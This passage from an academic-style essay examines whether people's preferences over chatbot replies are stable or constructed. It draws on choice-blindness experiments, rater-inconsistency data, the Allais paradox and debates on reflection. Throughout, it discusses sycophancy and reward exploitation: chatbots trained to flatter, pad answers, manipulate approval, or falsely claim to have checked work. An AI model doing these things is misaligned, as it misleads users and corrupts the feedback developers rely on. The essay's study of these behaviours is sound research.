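
Swapping the faces people had chosen changed their later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again. People chose the same face 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap and 43.8% after one they hadn't noticed.

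The last figure partly reflects which people missed the swaps, since someone with a weak preference may be more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently later. Comparing 93.3% with 56.6% is fairer because the researchers decided at random which choices to swap. Confusion from the trick might explain that drop by making people's second choices more random, but it wouldn't explain the ratings they gave the faces one at a time at the end. The rejected faces scored 5.2 out of 10 after a swap and 4.6 without one, while the scores of the chosen faces hardly differed.

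A second experiment tested whether people had come to like a face just because they had looked at it longer. Some participants held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 61% for participants who had been through the card trick. Believing they had chosen the face therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of looking at it longer.

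It is less clear how long such changes last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a similar shift in ratings of faces on the same day, but it had disappeared when 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later. Shifts in political opinions lasted longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people marked how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, and the researchers then secretly moved two of each person's marks to the opposite side of the scale. People corrected about half of these changes. A week later, their opinions were still closer to the false answers than at first, especially if the researchers had asked them to explain the answers and they had argued for a position they never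 took.

These experiments suggest that having to justify a choice can strengthen a preference the person didn't have before. Wu's experiment doesn't show whether this happens with chatbot replies, because the participants never chose between the same replies again.

### Scoring the same reply twice

Some raters have contradicted themselves without being tricked. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot replies that people rated on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help.

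The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four types:

| Type of inconsistency | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Error in carrying out the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
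| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, rated 63 and 85 |

These figures can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers counted only inconsistent cases. In their original, wider set of identical and nearly identical exchanges, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (about 20%) differed by 15 points or more. The types also depend on the researchers' own judgment. They report that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content reflected a lack of opinion, but they had defined that type partly by whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about. The person who rated the greeting may have had no opinion of it, been careless, or used the scale differently each time.

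They also examined whether rewording a prompt changed people's ratings, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for much the same thing in different words. Across 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 or less in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by adjusting boron and suppressing automatic shutdown.

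Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, but the rater may have lacked a fact. The second request sounds more like ordinary engineering, and a rater who didn't know what boron does in a reactor could have missed the danger. In that case, explaining the request might have been enough to bring the two ratings together. The raters were also judging prompts, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about how people judge a chatbot's answers.

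### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of how often people repeat their choices between answers. People compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT questions, where only one reply drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

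Preferences that people had called strong lasted better than slight ones:

| First judgment | Same reply preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |

We would expect this if people have firm preferences about some pairs and improvise on others. But with so few comparisons, a gap this large could easily arise by chance. People could also call the replies about the same, so some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to a tie, which is a milder contradiction than a reversal.

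The overall rate is also compatible with quite different pictures of the raters. Suppose, ignoring ties, that a rater prefers one reply in every pair and picks it with probability $p$ each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 68% when $p$ is 0.8, so the raters might have leaned clearly toward one reply in every pair but sometimes picked the other. Alternatively, they might have had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chosen at random in the other 64%. They would then agree with themselves in all of the first group and half of the second, which also gives 68%.

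Asking a third time wouldn't show whether raters waver a little on every pair or have no view on most pairs, because either kind of rater would make three matching choices 52% of the time. Asking a fourth time would help, because the first kind would split two against two on about 15% of pairs and the second kind on 24%.

People can be steadier when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Depending on the kind of similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, and the average change was at most a third of a point. This was another small study, but it suggests that the inconsistency isn't just because AI text is tiring to read.

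### Training a reward model on scrambled choices

If raters waver, some of the choices that a reward model learns from are close to random. Wu simulated this by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, so that the rejected answer counted as the chosen one. Wu then tested how well the reward models predicted raters' choices in a separate, unaltered set of comparisons.

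| Choices reversed | Drop in accuracy (points) | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell slowly at first, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice that three in ten choices were wrong. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner. Wu halved it by reversing about 16% of the choices for the smaller of two reward models and 33% for the larger.

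If half of the choices are reversed at random, the data contain no information about what raters prefer. Yet Wu found that a reward model trained on such data tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and length. Wu compares this with 0.16 for the model trained on intact data, but the 0.16 figure is an ordinary correlation, which also takes the size of the score differences into account. By that measure, the model trained on noise had a correlation of only 0.15, because its scores were all close to zero. The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of reversed choices went from none to 30% is better evidence that noise strengthens length bias.

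The raters can't have taught the last model to favor length, because Wu had removed any consistent link between length and their choices. The tendency must have come from the reward model itself, its training, or chance patterns in the scrambled data. Inconsistent raters might therefore contribute to length bias without favoring length, by giving the reward model so little to learn from that it relies on a simple feature like length. This would help explain why reward models exaggerate people's preference for longer answers.

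Wu also tested what happens when a developer relies on such a model. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and Wu kept the one the reward model scored highest. The reward model trained on noise gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew. But the reward model trained on intact data scored those answers no higher than answers picked at random.

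In another version, Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers had the closest scores. This changed which answer the reward model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest winners. Wu suggests that raters are most likely to be unstable on close calls. But a rater with no view on a pair would contradict the recorded choice only about half the time, so reversing every close call is more like a consistent bias than random wavering.

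### Random wavering and a push in one direction

Random inconsistency in raters' judgments doesn't give a chatbot anything to exploit. If raters choose at random between a flattering answer and a plain one, each wins half the time, and the reward model won't learn to score either higher. A chatbot can exploit unstable judgments only if some cue consistently shifts them in the same direction.

Suppose that a share $u$ of judgments are unstable. Raters choose the answer with the cue in a share $s$ of their stable judgments and a share $q$ of their unstable ones, so the cue wins overall in a share

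$$(1-u)\,s + u\,q$$

The table uses invented numbers in which stable judgments favor the cue only 40% of the time. As in the earlier example of compliments, the drift penalty is β = 0.1 and the starting model uses the cue in 20% of its answers.

| Unstable judgments | How often the cue wins overall | Answers with the cue after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.4% |
| Half, decided by coin flip | 45% | 3.3% |
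| Half, won by the cue 70% of the time | 55% | 65% |

If raters' unstable judgments are random, they weaken the raters' resistance to a cue such as length or flattery but never turn it into support. If the cue sways those judgments, training makes it common in the chatbot's answers even though the raters' stable judgments were against it. This is the clearest way a chatbot could exploit constructed preferences.

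Some cues do influence choices in this way. The card trick made people more likely to choose a face they had rejected, simply because they believed they had chosen it before. In their driving game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices follow a particular way of judging a stretch of driving, such as by the points it earned or by how far it fell short of the best possible driving. Showing people the relevant calculations or training them worked more reliably than rewording the question. The researchers believe they changed how people applied their goals, not the goals themselves. When they trained people in one setting and tested them in another, those taught one of the ways of judging no longer followed it, possibly because the task was too tiring.

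Language models used as judges also respond to pressure. Wu had 15 of them choose between two replies, then calmly but falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost never accepted this. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and said the other reply was much better, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of human raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The 13-point gap is between different people, so it doesn't show that anything pushed the inconsistent raters toward leniency. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

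Agreement between raters can't settle whether their preferences are stable or constructed on the spot either. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten people rated examples under differently worded instructions. Their agreement was about 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and rewording moved it by only 0.07. This suggests the ratings weren't very noisy, but raters would still agree with each other if new wording pushed them all the same way.

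For length and flattery, the evidence for each part of the argument comes from separate studies. The validation experiments showed that a more validating chatbot can win higher ratings, and the retest showed that people don't always repeat their choices. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to measure how stable people's judgments are on the pairs where the longer or more flattering answer won. None of these studies was designed to do that. Wu tested whether people notice a swap, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores, and the three-day retest was part of a study of personal information in replies.

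Repeating those pairs unchanged wouldn't be enough, because the cue would still be there. A rater swayed by the same compliment both times would look consistent. In the gambling experiments, too, some students chose the safer bet every time and still put a higher price on the other one.

Researchers could instead find pairs on which a person wavers, then add a compliment to one of the answers. A large effect wouldn't show that the preference was constructed on the spot, because even a stable liking for compliments would affect close calls most. A liking strong enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing an answer to 60% would raise a 90% chance only to about 93%. A more telling test would also vary whether people choose the answer they would rather receive or the one they would rather act on. If the compliment has the same effect under both questions, they probably just like compliments. If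 it makes them favor an answer under one question and reject it under the other, how much they valued the compliment depended partly on the question.

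## Whether reflection uncovers a preference or creates one

Critics who describe flattery or padding as a betrayal of what users really want usually appeal to reflection. Users may approve at first, but they would disown that approval if they thought about it properly, so they must have wanted something else all along. In steps, the argument is:

1. A user approved of an answer when asked.
2. On reflection, the user would reject it.
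3. What people would judge on reflection is what they already preferred.
4. So the answer won approval against the user's own preference.

The prediction in step 2 held in the shopping study, but few studies of length or flattery have tested it on the same people. Even where it holds, the conclusion depends on step 3, which is much harder to test.

Suppose a man shows a chatbot his wedding speech, it calls the speech perfect, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. The next day he decides the praise was useless. He may have learned that one of his jokes would upset the bride. He may have wanted blunt criticism from the start and been too nervous to notice that he wasn't getting any. Or he may never have thought about what sort of feedback he wanted until a friend told him that good writers welcome criticism. He changes his mind in all three cases, but only in the second did he already have a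 preference about feedback that the reply betrayed.

Agreement among people who reflect also doesn't show whether reflection uncovered a preference or created one, because reflection can reliably lead everyone to the same new judgment. Anyone who works out 17 × 24 correctly will get 408, but most people had no belief about the answer before calculating it.

A defender of the argument can reply that someone can have a preference without having thought about it. Most people would rather keep both thumbs than lose one, though they have never considered the question. In this sense, a user already prefers blunt criticism if they were disposed to choose it under every fair form of reflection. That makes step 3 true almost by definition, but it makes step 2 more demanding, because the user must reject the flattering answer under all of those forms, not just the one the critic has in mind.

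### How Savage corrected himself

The best-known case of someone disowning a choice on reflection comes from a conference in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between imaginary gambles. Savage was there to present a theory of rational choice, and his answers violated one of its principles.

The table describes the gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets:

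| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because it would make him rich for certain. He also preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because he would probably win nothing with either and might as well try for the larger prize. But tickets 12–100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a result that is the same whichever option someone picks shouldn't affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

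Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error," though he still felt drawn to his original answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, find his reasoning coherent. But they deny that it supports the common view in behavioral economics that researchers can identify errors in other people's choices and design policies to counteract them. Violating a principle shows only that some choices conflict. Savage could also have satisfied his principle by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. To identify the mistaken choice, an observer would have to find a fault in the thinking behind it.

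The same problem arises when a user likes a flattering reply on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday. The change doesn't show whether liking it was a lapse or rejecting it came from a bad mood.

### Letting people resolve their own inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people correct their own choices. They first showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six principles of rational choice. One was transitivity, under which someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. For each principle, participants decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. Between 82% and 90% let the principle determine the choice.

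People might have agreed to any rule an experimenter offered. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 11% accepted these opposite rules.

Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Endorsing a principle didn't help people follow it. Those who had endorsed one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be chance. Finally, the researchers showed each participant every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was:

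| What participants did | Conflicts with the six principles (468) | Conflicts with the opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and one of the six principles, they kept the principle nearly four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. This is better evidence of an earlier commitment than Savage's story, because participants had endorsed the principle before they saw any conflict, and they treated the opposite rules quite differently.

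It is weaker evidence that participants already had a preference between the gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't claim to know why people made the mistakes, and they allow that people may simply like their choices to be consistent. One participant said that the choices that broke the rules had been the hardest, and that they ended up switching them all to match the rule. Someone who settles a hard choice with a rule may be using the rule to form a preference.

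The results also varied between principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck's independence principle is closely related to the one Savage broke, and participants changed their choices to fit it in only 34% of conflicts. They gave up the principle in 16% and left 47% unresolved.

In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and gave up the principle in 24%. For the opposite principle, the figures were 31% and 22%. These participants were less attentive, and their revisions don't show that they cared more about this sensible principle than about its opposite. Those who scored above average on a test of careful thinking gave up independence about as often as they changed their choices to fit it. If reflection uncovered a commitment to independence, we might expect more reflective people to defend it more.

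The unresolved conflicts are hard to interpret. Some people may have stood by both their choice and the principle, as Savage partly did when he still felt drawn to his first answers. Others were probably tired. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, the share of conflicts they left unresolved rose from 33% the first time they faced one for a given principle to 65% the last time.

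### Arguments that persuade in both directions

According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tested whether people regard such violations as mistakes. In an older one, *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) had 29 people choose between imaginary gambles like Allais's. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read Savage's case for it, those who followed it read Allais's case for breaking it, and everyone chose again. The second time, 17 of the 29 made the choices Allais expected, which break the principle.

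Slovic and Tversky also gave the arguments to a different group before they chose. These people tended to rate Allais's argument more highly, but then mostly chose in line with Savage's principle. The groups were small and contained different people, so the order may not explain the difference. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that one procedure shows what people would prefer after reflection in general.

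Economists have since repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people broke the principle, and 32 of them switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. The other 87 had followed the principle, and 33 of them switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument. So 65 people changed sides, but the number breaking the principle only rose from 60 to 61. A researcher who had looked at only one group would have concluded that reflection moves people toward Savage's view or away from it, depending on the group.

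The changes were not all arbitrary, though. People can break the principle in two ways, and Allais defended only one. The two were about equally common before the arguments, but afterwards 50 people broke the principle in the way he defended and only 11 in the other way. Reflection mostly removed the choices that nobody had argued for, and it left people divided where there were arguments on both sides.

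### What reflection adds, and how to allow for it

Reflection can change the preference it is meant to reveal, because it brings in considerations of its own. Someone who has to give reasons may favor whichever answer is easier to defend. Someone who sees their own inconsistency may change an answer to avoid looking foolish. Some choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can even come to prefer an option because they have justified choosing it.

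A simple model separates the two influences. Let $\theta$ be how strongly a user already leans toward a plain reply over a flattering one, and let $d$ be the push from a particular way of reflecting. The verdict is

$$v = \theta + d$$

A single verdict can't distinguish a strong lean from a strong push. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic of flattery pushes users 2 points toward the plain reply, while a defender of encouragement pushes them 2 points the other way:

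| Earlier lean ($\theta$) | Verdict after hearing the critic | Verdict after hearing the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |

All three users prefer the plain reply after hearing the critic, but only the user with a lean of 3 also prefers it after hearing the defender. When someone revises their judgment in the same direction under different pressures, something other than those pressures is probably responsible, and an earlier preference is the obvious candidate.

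A preference can be settled in direction but not in degree. The same user prefers the plain reply either way, but by anything from 1 to 5 points. Someone may always reject false reassurance about a medical symptom yet have no fixed view on how gently a chatbot should tell them the truth. Lying to reassure them would betray a preference, but being very gentle would not. Critics of exploits therefore don't need to show that users have a precise ideal for every quality of an answer.

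The test works only if the pressures differ. If everyone has learned that they ought to value honesty, they may all reject flattery on reflection, whoever asks them, but still enjoy it. Researchers could check for this by comparing verdicts that people explain to someone else with verdicts they give privately and without reasons.

Reflection is also harder to rely on when a persuasive chatbot takes part in it. A user who suspects flattery may well ask the same chatbot whether it was being too kind. If developers reward lasting approval, training could favor replies that admit to the flattery so graciously that the user approves again. The chatbot would then be influencing the judgments used to evaluate it, so at least some of those judgments would have to come from people who had reflected without consulting it.

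### What developers take a rating to be

Whether an exploit makes a rating wrong depends partly on what the rating was for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their choice settles the matter because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote does.

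Coyne asks whether confusion between these roles helps explain sycophancy but leaves the question open. The last column of the table applies the roles to exploits:

| Role of the raters | Coyne's example | What an exploit betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgment | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | What the developers wanted |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether advice on a drug dose is correct | The aim of getting the fact right |
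| Evidence about a community's views | Whether quoting offensive song lyrics is acceptable | The views of the wider community |
| Authority | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer | Unclear, if the raters' choice settles the question |

Ratings can be wrong whether raters are providing evidence or applying the developers' judgment, but in the second case the preference they fail to express is the developers'. Wen's raters were providing evidence about whether programs worked, and a persuasive error made that evidence less reliable. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, "to our preferences," and they favored raters who agreed with them. If flattery had won those raters over, it would have worked against OpenAI's preferences, whatever the raters or users wanted.

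If raters have authority, no further fact makes their choice mistaken, but an exploit could still spoil the way they reached it. People don't usually accept a vote won by lying to the voters, even on a question with no correct answer. A false claim about a product would therefore undermine a rater's authority, but a compliment that the rater recognized and enjoyed might not.

Most raters don't have this kind of authority anyway. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative group, and developers who have agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Chatbot Arena's visitors are neither random nor representative. A user has a good claim to decide how a chatbot talks to them, but training on their thumbs-up also changes how it talks to everyone else.

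Developers often leave raters' role unclear. Coyne suggests that vague instructions lead some raters to try to follow company policy while others apply community standards or their own. A similar mix-up could contribute to sycophancy. A user who gives a thumbs-up may mean only that a reply was pleasant, and a developer who treats it as evidence of good advice will train the chatbot to be pleasant. This can happen even when both of them are right about what the user prefers.

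Even raters who understand their role may have to decide what matters most. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare them to judges, who must weigh conflicting principles. In their example, a user who feels tired and can't concentrate asks for advice, and the rater's choice depends on how they balance accuracy, referral to a doctor, and avoiding needless alarm. Judges have to explain their decisions, and other courts can review them, but a rater usually just picks an answer. If the rater picks the reassuring answer, the record doesn't show whether they decided that avoiding alarm mattered most or were swayed by the soothing tone.

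Coyne recommends rating each quality separately and giving raters a role suited to that quality. Accuracy ratings would then count as evidence, while developers could decide on tone themselves. This would make some exploits easier to define, because if a warm tone raised an answer's accuracy score, a rater would have made a mistake. It wouldn't show whether users had a settled preference about tone.

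### Exploits as conflicts between judgments

Charlie Steiner tries to do without a true preference in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum. He argues that people have no single set of true values. There are many reasonable ways to infer what someone wants from what they say and do, and these give different answers. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. The law is usually applied to RLHF by assuming that people do have true values, that their ratings measure those values imperfectly, and that training exploits the difference.

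On this view, an exploit is a conflict among a person's own judgments. The man with the wedding speech approved of the praise as he read it and thought it useless a day later. An optimizer that maximizes one of these judgments will do badly on the other. That is a problem even if neither was his true preference, so critics no longer have to prove what he wanted all along.

Some judgments seem to conflict only because they answer different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The same person can also interpret the word differently at different times. If a rater first judges a reply encouraging and later judges it uninformative, both judgments can be correct, and a developer could train for both qualities.

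When the conflict is real, someone still has to decide what the chatbot should do. In the earlier compliment example, suppose people choose the answer with the compliment 60% of the time at first, but only 40% a week later. Training on the first judgments would make compliments routine, and training on the later ones would almost eliminate them. If the two count equally, their effects cancel out and the share stays at the starting model's 20%. But this only preserves the starting model's habit, and no one has shown that 20% is the right amount.

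Steiner's way of choosing between judgments relies on people's preferences about how others should interpret them. Someone might want a chatbot to go by what they say when calm and discount what they say when upset. This approach is sensible, but such preferences are judgments too, and people may construct them when asked. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants expressed similar preferences when they endorsed rules for their own choices. When a rule and a choice conflicted, participants usually favored the rule, but they sometimes gave it up, and in more than a third of conflicts they favored neither.

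Simpler rules also have problems. Going by the latest judgment would favor a chatbot that makes people attached to it, since they might value it most after months of use. Going by the best-informed judgment works when one judgment rests on a false belief, as it did for the shoppers, but not when someone knows all the facts and still wavers about how much warmth they want. Steiner's account is therefore better for detecting an exploit than for deciding what should replace it. Detection still helps developers avoid optimizing hard for approval that people themselves dispute.

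This account can also miss the most successful exploits. Suppose a chatbot flatters someone so skillfully that they approve of it today, next week and a year from now. None of their judgments conflict, so on this account nothing has gone wrong, and any objection has to rest on something other than conflicting judgments.

### Wrongs that need no earlier preference

Deception is one such reason. If a chatbot invents a product's features, it misleads the user whether or not they had decided what they wanted from the product. The same is true of a chatbot that says it has checked someone's work when it hasn't.

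Manipulation is harder to define. A salesman who flatters an undecided customer into an expensive purchase may wrong them even if they had no secret preference for a cheaper product. The customer's lack of a settled view hardly excuses the salesman, since it made them easier to exploit. But friends and teachers also shape what undecided people want, and some of that influence is acceptable. The difference may be whether the influence works by giving people reasons that bear on their decision. Praise for a business plan gives the owner such a reason if it points to a real strength, but not if it would have been just as warm for any plan.

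Another possible test is whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. Flattery might pass this test too easily, since the warning banners didn't significantly reduce its influence. A fairer test would be to point out the flattery in the person's own conversation.

A chatbot doesn't need to intend any of this. If flattery raises approval, training will favor it, and the developers chose what to reward. Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping most of the control. A company that decided which user reactions to count and how heavily to weigh them would have a poor defense in saying that users liked the flattery.

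An exploit can also be wrong because of the harm it does. If OpenAI's withdrawn update encouraged someone to act impulsively, that person may have suffered for it even without a prior view on how a chatbot should talk. The harm may also fall on someone else. People who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict were less likely to apologize or admit fault than those who received critical advice. If some of them owed an apology, the people who never received one were harmed, whatever the user preferred.

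A critic who raises these objections needs a standard for calling a change harmful, which requires some idea of what is good for people, such as their health, relationships or an accurate view of themselves. Dietrich and colleagues describe how behavioral economists have tried to avoid imposing such ideas by promising to make people better off "as judged by themselves." A critic can't make that promise after granting that the user had no earlier preference and is content with the one the chatbot gave them, so the critic has to defend the standard openly, perhaps to a user who rejects it.
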